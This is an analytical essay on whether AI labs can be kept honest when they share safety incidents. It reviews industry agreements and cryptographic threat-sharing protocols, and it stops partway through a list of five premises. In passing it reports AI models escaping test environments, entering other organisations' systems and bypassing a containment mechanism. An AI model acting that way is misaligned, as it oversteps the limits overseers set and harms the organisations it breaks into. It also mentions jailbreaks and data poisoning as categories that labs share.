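# Free-riding and the threat of expulsion when AI labs share safety incidents

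## What AI labs tell each other about safety incidents

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have begun to tell each other about safety problems in those models while competing for the same customers and staff. A lab could learn from its rivals' reports without sharing its own problems. The question is whether the fear of being caught, and then losing its reputation and membership in the group, is enough to make it share them.

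People who design systems for sharing data on cyberattacks have often assumed that it is. Whether AI labs can assume the same depends a good deal on what they have agreed to tell each other, and there is little public information about that.

### Incident data

Incident data is what a lab knows about a safety failure, a near miss, a case of misuse or an exploitable flaw in its own models or operations. The lab is usually the first to have this information and often the only one.

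The most familiar flaw is the jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published several. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, helped alert researchers at other firms to these jailbreaks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions this briefly. The Forum did the same with the threat intelligence reports of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Those reports deal with misuse, where an outsider uses a working model to do harm, for example by having it write code to break into a computer system.

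A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed test incidents too. The incident that drew the most attention was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and code. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that the model responsible had bypassed an internal mechanism for keeping it off the web.

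Other labs run similar tests on similar models, so they would benefit from an account of how the isolation failed. A rival's sales team could also use that account to win customers from the lab that shared it.

Some incident data is about risks that have not yet led to an incident. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company had ignored those concerns (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Other labs were unlikely to learn of the concerns at the time unless someone at OpenAI told them.

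### Where the data can go

A lab can pass incident data to other labs, to a government or to the public. A sharing arrangement is a standing agreement that labs will pass this data to each other, directly or through a central body.

People confuse the first two routes often enough that the Forum wrote an issue brief to separate them, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing, in the Forum's usage, goes on all the time and in several directions. Firms pass on findings and lessons in the hope of preventing the next problem, and they do so because they trust each other to reciprocate. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, and usually a law or an order compels it. (The brief also covers incident response, the work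 of containing an incident and recovering from it.)

Some mishaps will not meet the criteria for a report to government. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses, false alarms and other early signs better than formal reporting does, partly because a very broad reporting duty could discourage firms from volunteering such things at all. That is sensible, but it means labs share near misses only if they choose to. A lab that says nothing about a near miss breaks no reporting rule, and the event may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

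The Forum, the labs' own association, writes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulator's penalty, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It also warns against making participation in a sharing forum trigger a duty to report to the government, because then "organizations will rationally limit what they share". The Forum expects its members to weigh the risks of each disclosure and to withhold information when those risks are too high.

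The Forum's comparison has no column for public disclosure, but public disclosure matters here because labs outside any sharing arrangement can read what other labs publish. It also overlaps with private sharing. The Forum's early briefings on jailbreaks and misuse drew on documents that Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing anyway, so a firm outside the Forum could have read much the same material. Members also get whatever their rivals share with the Forum but don't publish.

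Labs have good reasons to keep that category large, including the risk of being sued. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow brought a class action against OpenAI in a California court. Duball reports that they argue OpenAI cannot excuse itself on the grounds that the model acted autonomously.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

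The Forum's arrangement has the longest record of any between frontier labs. Its staff spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what firms could share and what legal protection they would need, and all the member firms signed the agreement in March 2025. In May 2026 the Forum listed six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

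The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
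- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow so that the specialists on each problem would get material they could act on. But some incidents fit the categories better than others. A jailbreak clearly belongs in the first category. A customer who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud is not attacking the chatbot, so the agreement would seem to cover the case only if the customer also used a jailbreak or revealed a dangerous capability. The Claude test incidents are even harder to place. They could count as model autonomy, or as a weakness that compromises the model's intended working. But one could also blame the test environment, which is neither a model nor a capability, so a lab that preferred to keep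 quiet about such an incident could argue that the agreement does not cover it.

The Forum is more exact about what members may do with the data they receive. It lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, model evaluations and safety research, and limits them to safety and security. One of the nine lets a lab generate synthetic training data to close known safety gaps in its models. Making a model safer in this way is hard to distinguish from improving the product, since customers also pay for reliability. The list still restricts members' use of the data on paper, but the Forum has published nothing comparable about what they must contribute.

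The information-sharing agreement is voluntary and probably doesn't oblige anyone to report a particular incident by a particular date. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, uses the verb "enables": signatories may now share things that lawyers might previously have told them to keep to themselves.

According to the update, members had by then shared information in all three categories, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Three months later, the Forum wrote that the sharing had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across the member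 firms.

There is no reason to doubt that members share something useful through the channel, but all of this is the Forum's own account, and it contains no counts or cases. Outsiders can't tell from it whether six firms contribute or two contribute and four only receive. The examples also lean towards the data that labs risk least by sharing. People find jailbreaks in every lab's models, so a firm that shares a collection of them admits little. Neither the update nor the brief mentions a member telling the others about a failure in its own operations.

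The Frontier Model Forum's overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three documents on the agreement: the announcement of 28 March 2025, the progress update of 16 February 2026 and the issue brief of 12 May 2026. It does not list the text of the agreement. None of the three documents gives the volume that each member has shared, and none mentions expulsion or a penalty for sharing nothing. The members may have settled these matters in private, in which case they know what they risk by not sharing and outsiders do not. They may equally have left them open.

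In February the Forum planned to expand the group through a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on that expansion in May.

### The White House Accord and the planned Standards Authority

Two newer initiatives could add to or compete with the Forum's channel, but so far neither is designed to share incident data between labs.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two-page text sets out four layers of control (Mascellino). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems. An internal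 team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Under this scheme, incidents are reported upwards within one company while an auditor observes. None of the four layers involves telling a competitor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They may well discuss incidents at those meetings, but the agreement doesn't commit them to telling each other.

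The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, who calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was a start. Two weeks later, in mid-October, Hiscott and Hendrycks still described its terms as voluntary.

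The other initiative is a plan by three of the signatories. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, though a bill in Congress would grant a narrow waiver for this kind of sharing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported the same day that the work included creating a standards body.

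*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, in The Information, cites unnamed sources who said the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had first wanted a body under federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, how labs report safety incidents, and the accreditation of independent auditors.

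According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's story, the planners want a stronger body than the Forum. The new body might test models itself and would specify how labs should carry out safety promises they have already made. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, remarking that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution.

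How much the Authority would change the handling of incident data depends on its enforcement powers and on who would receive the incident reports, both of which were undecided in late September 2026. The planners had not said whether a lab that concealed an incident would face a fine, expulsion or only a reprimand. Other labs would learn nothing from reports that the Authority kept to itself. If it passed them on, it would become a sharing arrangement, possibly the first among frontier labs with a published penalty.

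The three groups overlap without matching.

| Company | Forum agreement | White House Accord | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Signatory | Founder |
| Google | Member | Signatory | Founder |
| OpenAI | Member | Signatory | Founder |
| Meta | Member | Signatory | Not expected in the first round of evaluations |
| Amazon | Member | – | Undecided |
| Microsoft | Member | – | Undecided |
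| xAI | – | Signatory | Undecided |
| Nvidia | – | Signatory | Undecided |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a part in the Forum, the accord and the Authority. Meta shares information through the Forum and signed the accord, but 李 reports that the Authority's first evaluations would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, although its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will be excluded from writing the rules. The membership rules do not exist yet.

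xAI is the odd case. It trains frontier models and has signed the accord, yet it is not among the firms in the Forum's agreement. Unless the Forum's pilot with non-members has reached it, xAI owes the other labs no incident data and receives none from them beyond what they publish or pass on informally. The same goes for every Chinese developer, since none appears on any of the three lists.

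## What the honest-but-curious assumption covers and what it leaves out

Members of a sharing arrangement can misbehave in many ways, and guarding against each one makes the system slower or more complicated. Designers of systems for sharing cyber-threat data have often limited what they guard against by assuming that members are honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, meaning that they follow the agreed procedure and enter true data but try to learn all they can from what they receive.

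The assumption began as a claim about software, where it is reasonable. It is harder to defend when each member chooses what to enter, as an AI lab does when it decides whether to report a near miss.

### Goldreich's definition

The standard definition of an honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, party concerns protocols, which are agreed sequences of messages that let several parties compute something from their combined data. Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, describes a semi-honest party as one that follows the protocol but keeps a record of everything it computes and receives. The party can then analyse this record for clues about the other parties' data.

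A protocol is private if this record is worth nothing to the party beyond the result it was supposed to get. Goldreich makes that exact by asking whether the party could have produced the record on its own. Suppose party 1 holds the data x, party 2 holds y, and party 1 is supposed to learn f₁(x, y). Everything that party 1 sees during the protocol is its view:

view₁(x, y) = (x, r, m₁, …, mₜ)

Here r stands for the random choices that party 1 makes along the way, and m₁ to mₜ are the messages it receives. The protocol is private if there is an efficient algorithm S₁, known as a simulator, such that for every x and y

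S₁(x, f₁(x, y)) ≈ view₁(x, y)

and a similar simulator S₂ for party 2. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart, except with negligible probability. The simulator never sees y or any of the real messages. If it can still forge a convincing record from x and the result, then the real messages gave party 1 no further usable information about y. (Functions that involve randomness of their own need a slightly stronger condition, but comparing two lists does not.)

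A protocol that meets the definition hides only what the result doesn't reveal. If two labs use such a protocol to add up their incident counts, each can still subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's.

Goldreich expects semi-honest behaviour for practical reasons. Changing a program inside a complex application may be harder than copying the messages that pass through it, and the operating system may keep copies anyway. *Secure and Scalable Circuit-based Protocol for Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2023) notes that most protocols of its type use the semi-honest model, and argues similarly that business restrictions and attestation (a technical check that a machine is running the approved software) make it difficult to tamper with the program. But a lab can leave out an incident without tampering with anything, by not entering it.

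Papers on threat sharing strengthen the assumption to cover the data that members supply. Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2014), in *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation*, assume that a member follows the protocol and also "does not misrepresent any of its inputs". *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) has nearly the same wording. Troncoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues (2022), in *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity*, treat organisations as semi-honest when they process or use the data, but expect them to be honest when they supply it. They add that a stricter setting could do without this expectation.

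Freudiger and colleagues go further and assume that members accept every request to collaborate and never quit a protocol halfway. They justify assuming honest inputs partly by arguing that members who misbehave will eventually be caught, which is a claim about behaviour rather than cryptography.

### Malicious and covert members

Cryptographers have a much more pessimistic model, in which a malicious party may do anything. They define security against such a party by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one in which every party gives its data to a trusted go-between, who computes the results and returns them. The real protocol is secure if a malicious party can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary one.

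The malicious model still permits some kinds of harm, because even a perfectly trustworthy go-between could not stop them. Goldreich lists three: a party can refuse to take part, replace its data before it begins, or quit early. A party that quits at the right moment gets its own result and leaves the other side with none. The last two let a lab free-ride on a sharing arrangement, either by removing the embarrassing records before it submits the rest or by disconnecting once it has its result.

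Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, thought neither the semi-honest nor the malicious model fitted companies very well. They considered semi-honest security suitable only where the parties essentially trust each other, and protocols for the malicious model were then too slow for most practical purposes. Their covert party is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to be caught, because it fears embarrassment and bad press. Players in an online game have a similar worry, because the others may expel them for cheating.

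Aumann and Lindell measure the protection with a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party's strategy would let it cheat successfully with probability q, the others must catch it with probability at least ε × q. If ε is 0.5, a strategy that works 40 per cent of the time carries at least a 20 per cent risk of exposure.

Designers can choose ε. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol for two parties, one party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens all but one to check them. A single bad copy escapes only if it happens to be the one left closed, which has a chance of 1 in ℓ. A second safeguard splits each piece of input into m random parts, and together they give

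ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three parts give a deterrence factor of one half, and ten of each give about nine tenths.

In the basic covert model, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model to give that party a certificate it can publish, and a malicious party cannot forge one to frame an innocent member. A group considering expulsion would want both properties.

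The covert model doesn't detect a lab that submits a false list of incidents, though it looks like a good fit for rival labs and comes closer than the other models to the idea that fear of exposure keeps members honest. Aumann and Lindell count something as cheating only if it would have been impossible with the trusted go-between, and a lab could give the go-between a false list too. Even with a deterrence factor of 1, the protocol would never flag a lab that withheld every incident it has ever had.

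### How two labs could compare lists of abusive accounts

Private set intersection finds the items that two lists have in common without revealing the others. It is among the most useful of these protocols for threat sharing, and a clear example of where the honest-but-curious assumption matters.

Suppose two labs each keep a list of accounts that they have banned for abuse. People whom one lab bans may well move on to the other, so both labs would like to know which accounts are on both lists. Neither wants to hand over its whole list, which would show a competitor how much abuse it has and how good it is at finding it. Lab A has banned accounts 11, 24 and 37. Lab B has banned accounts 24, 58, 63 and 90. (The numbers stand for something the labs could both recognise, such as an email address.)

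The labs could try exchanging hashes. A hash function turns any item into a string that looks random, and the same item always gives the same string. But anyone can compute a hash, so Lab A could take a million email addresses, hash them all and see which ones are on Lab B's list. The labs need a function that Lab A can't compute without Lab B's help. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, describe an exchange from earlier work that provides one. Two labs could use it like this:

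1. Lab B picks a secret number K.
2. Lab A uses a public hash function to turn account 24 into a number, H(24). It raises this to a random power r and sends the result to Lab B. Because of r, Lab B cannot tell which account it is dealing with.
3. Lab B raises what it received to the power K and sends it back.
4. Lab A raises that to the power 1/r, which cancels r and leaves H(24)^K. It hashes this together with the account to get a label, and does the same for accounts 11 and 37.
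5. Lab B knows K, so it computes the labels of its own four accounts directly. It shuffles them and sends them over.
6. Lab A looks for labels that appear in both sets and finds the one for account 24.

A small example shows why the labels agree. The labs keep only remainders after division by 23, and H(24) is 4, r is 3 and K is 5. Lab A computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. Lab B raises 18 to the fifth power and sends back the remainder, 3. Here, raising to the fourth power undoes raising to the third, so Lab A computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. Lab B also gets 12 when it computes 4⁵ directly. Real protocols use numbers so large that Lab A cannot work out K from what it sees.

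Lab A now knows that account 24 is on both lists and that Lab B's list has four entries. The labels for 58, 63 and 90 look random to Lab A. Lab B knows only that Lab A asked about three accounts, unless Lab A reports the match or the labs run the protocol again with their roles swapped.

Organisations could use a protocol like this now. CANARIE, which runs a network for Canadian research and education institutions, collects logs from 106 of them to find internet addresses that contact several institutions in a short time. The institutions currently send those logs in plain text. Arpaci and colleagues built a semi-honest protocol that reveals an address only if it appears in the logs of at least three institutions, and tested it on a week of real data. The slowest hourly run, with 40 institutions taking part, took 438 seconds.

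For AI labs, the method suits some incident data better than others. Freudiger and colleagues found, using about 2 billion log entries, that organisations which shared only their common attackers could predict future attacks almost as well as those which shared everything. That result is encouraging for sharing lists of accounts. But an intersection contains only what both sides already have, and the most valuable incident report is usually about something that has happened to only one lab so far. If a lab's model escaped from its test environment, the lab would find no match for the event, and its rivals would learn nothing. The method also matches only identical items, and two labs would not describe the same jailbreak in identical words.

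### Entering guesses

Lab A has followed every step so far. Now suppose it adds account 58 to its list, although it has never banned that account. The protocol runs as before, and Lab A gets a second match. Lab A learns that Lab B banned account 58, which an honest comparison would not have revealed.

Through input substitution, Lab A could enter the addresses of large customers it hopes to win, to see whether any have fallen out with Lab B. It could also enter accounts it knows belong to a hacking group. If none match, Lab B has probably failed to notice the group, which might interest a customer choosing between the two labs.

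A protocol that is secure against malicious parties does not prevent this. Arpaci and colleagues write that even under the malicious model these protocols "remain vulnerable to input substitution attacks", and *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) makes the same point. Malicious security guarantees only that Lab A can do no more harm than it could with the trusted go-between. Lab A could have given the go-between a list with account 58 on it, and the go-between would have reported the match because it had no way to know whom Lab A had banned.

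Substitution can also hide a match. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) gives the example of a user who checks whether a password is on a server's list of compromised credentials. A malicious server can run the protocol on a made-up list that produces no match, and the user will keep using the password. Similarly, Lab B could drop account 24 from its list, perhaps because the customer is well known and the story would be embarrassing. Lab A would then find no match, and it could not tell whether Lab B had dropped the account or had never had a problem with it.

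Designers can limit the guessing by capping the length of Lab A's list, since Lab B has to process each entry, but a list long enough to be useful still leaves room for many guesses. A threshold helps more. If an account shows up only when three labs have it, a guess by Lab A succeeds only if two other labs have the account, and Lab A can't tell which two. But the labs then no longer hear about accounts that only two of them have seen. Neither measure prevents omissions, and a threshold makes them more damaging, since one lab's omission can keep an account below the threshold for all the labs.

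### Four kinds of misconduct

A member can let the others down in four ways. Withholding is failing to report an incident that the arrangement covers, and it is the usual form of free-riding. Distortion is reporting false, vague or late data. Curiosity is trying to learn more from the exchange than the agreed result. Exploitation is using properly received data to compete, such as by winning a rival's customers or staff.

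| Misconduct | Example | Honest-but-curious assumption | Protocols secure against malicious parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Lab B leaves account 24 off its list | Rules it out by fiat | Do not prevent it |
| Distortion | Lab B enters an account it never banned | Rules it out by fiat | Block malformed entries and messages, but not false entries |
| Curiosity | Lab A studies the messages for clues about Lab B's other accounts | Expects it, and cryptography contains it | Contain it, except for what guessing reveals |
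| Exploitation | Lab A uses a match to approach Lab B's former customer | Does not address it | Do not address it |

The cryptography protects well against a curious lab, but the permitted result can still leak some information. *AnonPSI* (2023) examines protocols that reveal how many items two lists have in common, and finds that this number can be enough to work out whether a particular person is on the other list. A lab can do this without entering anything false. If Lab A compares lists on Monday, adds one account and compares again on Tuesday, a count that has risen by one very likely means that the new account is on Lab B's list too.

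A lab guesses when it enters an account it never banned in order to learn more. The threat-sharing version of the honest-but-curious assumption rules this out, because the lab has misrepresented its input. The assumption is therefore more generous than its name suggests, since a really curious competitor would want to guess.

The honest-but-curious assumption takes the most for granted about withholding. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues open their paper by saying that organisations hold back confidential data from one another and share only a small part of what they have. They propose keeping each organisation's records on its own premises and computing joint statistics under encryption. An organisation has less reason to leave out a record if nobody else can read it.

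This is the best case for a technical answer to free-riding, and it is probably right for some data. A lab that would not hand over its logs might well contribute to an encrypted count of jailbreak attempts. But encryption only makes reporting less risky. It doesn't give the lab a reason to do the work, and a lab that enters only half of its records still receives the joint statistics. Encryption also can't hide an incident whose value to other labs lies in the details. If the isolation of a test environment fails, other labs need to read how it failed before they can check their own.

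Much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange is of this second sort. A collection of jailbreaks or an improved safety protocol is useful to a lab only if its staff can read it. Cryptography can therefore hide little from the recipients, and the exchange depends almost entirely on the "honest" half of the honest-but-curious assumption.

The definitions do not cover how a party later exploits what it learns. Goldreich allows a semi-honest party to compute anything it likes from its own data and its result, and the protocol passes the simulation test as long as the party learns nothing else. Lab A is entitled to know that account 24 is on both lists, and no protocol can stop its sales staff from finding out. The Forum tries to deal with this by contract, through its list of permitted uses, but that works only if members would notice a breach and act on it.

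The honest-but-curious assumption stipulates that members don't free-ride, and it doesn't address exploitation. Anyone who relies on it for a group of competitors needs a separate argument that members have good reason to report their own incidents and not to use each other's reports against one another.

### Stronger protocols and checks on the data

Designers may have adopted the honest-but-curious assumption to save computing time, and there is some evidence that they can now drop it. In Goldreich's general method for forcing malicious parties to follow the protocol, each party commits to its input and then proves that every message it sends follows from that input and the agreed program. This used to take a great deal of computing time. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* that two parties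 can now compare lists of millions of items in less than a second, and that the protocols behind those results can also withstand malicious parties.

Comparisons among more than two parties have lagged behind. Ling and colleagues' maliciously secure protocol for these comparisons ran up to 23 times faster than the best earlier one on a local network and up to 6.4 times faster over a wide-area network, although it was slower in some settings. It requires that the designated sender and the designated receiver do not collude. It would probably be practical for six labs with lists of ordinary size.

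Ling and colleagues' protocol would not give the labs the protection they need, because it does not check whether the data a party enters is true or complete. It only holds each party to that data, within limits. Its formal guarantee allows a corrupted party to submit any set up to a maximum size, and a corrupted sender can even remove items from its set after the other sets are fixed.

Goldreich notes that if the other parties can verify a party's data, that party must either take part with the correct data or stay out. *Faster Secure Comparisons* suggests certifying inputs as a defence against guessing. Someone both labs trust would sign each entry, and the protocol would reject unsigned ones. For example, a payment company might be able to confirm that Lab A had a customer with a given card. But signing individual entries only keeps false ones out. To stop a lab from omitting true ones,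 someone would have to sign the complete list, which would require knowing everything that belongs on it.

*Sharing in a Trustless World* (Nguyen, Asghar and colleagues, 2021) describes DataRing, the most direct attempt to catch members who want to benefit from the others' data without contributing their own. DataRing relies on two servers that already know a small random sample of each participant's true records. The participant does not know which records are in the sample.

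DataRing's servers first draw an encrypted random portion of the dataset a participant has submitted and check that it contains enough of the records they already know. The participants then ask each other questions of the form "how many of your records match this description?", and the servers mix in test questions whose answers they know. All the questions arrive encrypted, so the participant can't tell which ones are tests. If it answers a test question incorrectly, the servers expel it from the system and discard its answers.

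This works well for large datasets. A participant with 500,000 records has to use at least 97.15 per cent of its true data to have a 95 per cent chance of passing the first check, so a bank that hid a substantial share of its transactions would run a big risk of failing.

A lab's serious incidents differ from the bank's records mainly because there are so few of them. The permitted shortfall of 2.85 per cent would let the bank hide about 14,000 records, but a lab may need to hide only one. The test questions would be unlikely to expose one missing record, because each participant adds random noise to its answers to protect the people in the records, and the servers must accept any answer within a margin. The margin is about 30 records either way by Nguyen and colleagues' formula, with ten questions, a privacy setting of 1 and a willingness to reject one honest answer in twenty.

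DataRing also depends on conditions that labs may not be able to meet. Participants must state the size of their datasets honestly, and they must not collude. Most importantly, someone must give the servers a true sample before the sharing begins. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the law requires this, as it does when financial intelligence agencies demand transaction records from banks. An earlier system, Helen, has each participant commit to an encrypted summary of its data and checks later answers against that summary. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Helen relies on the participant to build the summary from its complete and true data.

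All these checks compare what a lab enters with an existing signature, sample or summary. A bank transaction leaves a record even when it reflects badly on the bank, but a near miss in a test environment may leave only a few lines in a log and the memories of the staff who saw it. If nobody writes it up as an incident, it is missing from the dataset, from the dataset's stated size and from any sample the servers draw, so the checks find no mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their system will not catch every cheat even among banks, and expect the legal and reputational consequences of exposure to deter cheating where the checks fall short.

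## The argument that reputation and expulsion keep members honest

Many designers of data-sharing systems, including DataRing's, rely on fear of exposure to deter cheating, but few explain why it should. The full argument is that other members will eventually catch anyone who misbehaves, that the culprit will then lose its reputation and its membership, and that members behave because they know this.

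The argument is about incentives, so we can calculate when it holds. The answer depends heavily on how soon the other members catch a free-rider.

### Who argues the point and who assumes it

Freudiger and colleagues come closest to making this argument for threat data. They admit that a malicious member could inject false entries to pry into a partner's data, but they call the honest-but-curious assumption "realistic". They write that organisations can form long-lasting relations, which reduces the risk because "misbehaving entities will eventually get caught". They add that members could borrow techniques from peer-to-peer networks to detect bad behaviour. They don't say how long detection would take or what would happen to a member who was caught.

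The nearest thing to a penalty comes a few lines later, in the discussion of incentives. Data flows both ways, so each member benefits directly and can measure what its partners contribute. If the contributions look poor, it can refuse to collaborate. But no member refuses in the experiments, which measure how much sharing improves attack prediction, so the results are not evidence that members would share honestly.

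The way Freudiger and colleagues prepared their data supports the same conclusion. They used logs from DShield, a site to which people and organisations send records of suspicious connections, and removed contributors who had sent only one entry, or only a few on a single day. That cut the number of contributors from 800,000 to 188,522. This was sensible for a study of prediction, and many of those removed had probably seen little worth reporting, but a study of free-riding would have examined them first.

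In *Privacy and data balkanization*, Huberman and Hogg (2021) supply the missing penalty by linking reputation to a place in future dealings. They discuss organisations, such as hospitals, that want to know whether combining their data would be worth the trouble. They conclude that parties can do without the more complex cryptography if they "sufficiently value their reputation", for example because they want to take part in later negotiations over data. However, Huberman and Hogg are describing the case they discuss, and they give no evidence that organisations behave this way.

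Some defences of the assumption are about the parties who process the data, not the members who supply it. In *SEPIA*, Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues describe a system in which one group of machines supplies network data and another group computes on it. They think the computing machines will follow the protocol. If the networks that supply the data also run these machines, they will want a correct result. If outsiders run them, the networks will have chosen operators with a good reputation or will be paying them.

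Wanting a correct result gives a lab good reason to compute honestly but little reason to supply honest data. Suppose six labs add up their incident counts and one of them leaves out five incidents. The total is five too low, and only the lab that left them out knows how to correct it.

Elmisery and Sertovic (2019), in *Privacy Preserving Threat Hunting in Smart Home Environments*, also apply the reputation argument to a central operator. They consider it practical to assume that the operator of their system's coordinating server is not entirely malicious, because it seeks profit and a good reputation in the industry. They assume that the households sending in their logs are semi-honest, but give no reason.

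The most careful treatment of the semi-honest assumption comes from advertising. *On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes a system that Google staff built to work out how many people who saw an advertisement went on to buy the product. They chose semi-honest security partly because protection against malicious parties has much higher overhead, especially in communication. But the paper presents this choice as one part of a wider risk analysis, which would include the parties' incentives to deviate, the nature of the data, the level of trust between them, and whether contracts or code audits could enforce good behaviour. This seems the right way to treat the assumption, and it means AI labs would have to do their own analysis, since very little of the answer for advertisers applies to them.

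Other designers simply assume that members are honest. Arpaci and colleagues state the assumption in one sentence. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, a later paper by Freudiger's group, includes it in the definitions of its cryptographic tools and leaves the game theory of choosing partners to future work. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues give no reason for expecting honest data from suppliers. MISP Project's *SACTI* (2022), a tool for adding up how often organisations have sighted a threat, comes with a warning that it cannot stop a member from entering a false count.

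None of these works takes the argument all the way from misconduct to detection to expulsion.

### Systems with a penalty built in

Other researchers expect free-riding and design against it. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) describes organisations that join sharing communities but, because sharing feels risky, contribute too little for anyone else to benefit. Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing*, explain that reporting an attack may frighten an organisation's customers and let its competitors learn from its experience, while only reading reports carries almost no risk. Free-riding can also spread, because members who receive little have less reason to keep taking the risks of reporting.

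*TRADE* (2021) proposes a platform on which members earn credits, called karma, by contributing threat data and spend them to read other members' data. Members also rate the data they receive, and one that repeatedly submits poor data loses reputation until it can no longer read the critical reports, which amounts to gradual expulsion. A member that contributes nothing can't read others' data because it has no karma to spend. But a member could still earn karma with harmless reports and keep a damaging one to itself.

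*Shall we collaborate?* (2016) simulates a reputation penalty. After each round, every member updates its score for every other member. The score rises by a fixed fraction if the other member's information was useful. If it was not, the simulation checks the other member's strategy. A member whose strategy is to share keeps its score, since it presumably had nothing to offer, and a member whose strategy is to withhold loses a fixed fraction of its score. The rule is fair, but real members could not apply it, because they would see only that a partner had sent nothing and would have to guess why.

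Davidson, Fenn and Cid (2016), in *A Model for Secure and Mutually Beneficial Software Vulnerability Sharing*, do without future penalties. They consider two competing firms whose products rely on the same software, so that a bug in it threatens both. In an earlier model by Khouzani and colleagues, such firms may patch the bugs they find and leave the rival uninformed. Davidson and colleagues have the firms swap bugs of equal value instead:

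1. The protocol sets aside the bugs that both firms already know.
2. It adds up the value of what each firm has left.
3. The firms exchange bugs up to the smaller of the two totals.

If the firm with the smaller total holds back a bug, it immediately gets less in return, so nobody has to detect the omission. But the firm with the larger total can keep its surplus and still receive just as much, and the surplus could include whatever it would least like to reveal. The swap also relies on firms to label their bugs honestly. Davidson and colleagues prove their protocol secure only against semi-honest firms, and a dishonest one could pass off a trivial bug as a serious one.

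### The five premises

Put together from these pieces, the argument that reputation and expulsion keep members honest needs five premises:

1. Membership is worth more to a member than it costs.
2. The other members detect misconduct.
3. Detection leads to expulsion, a loss of reputation, or both.
4. That loss outweighs what the member gained by misbehaving.
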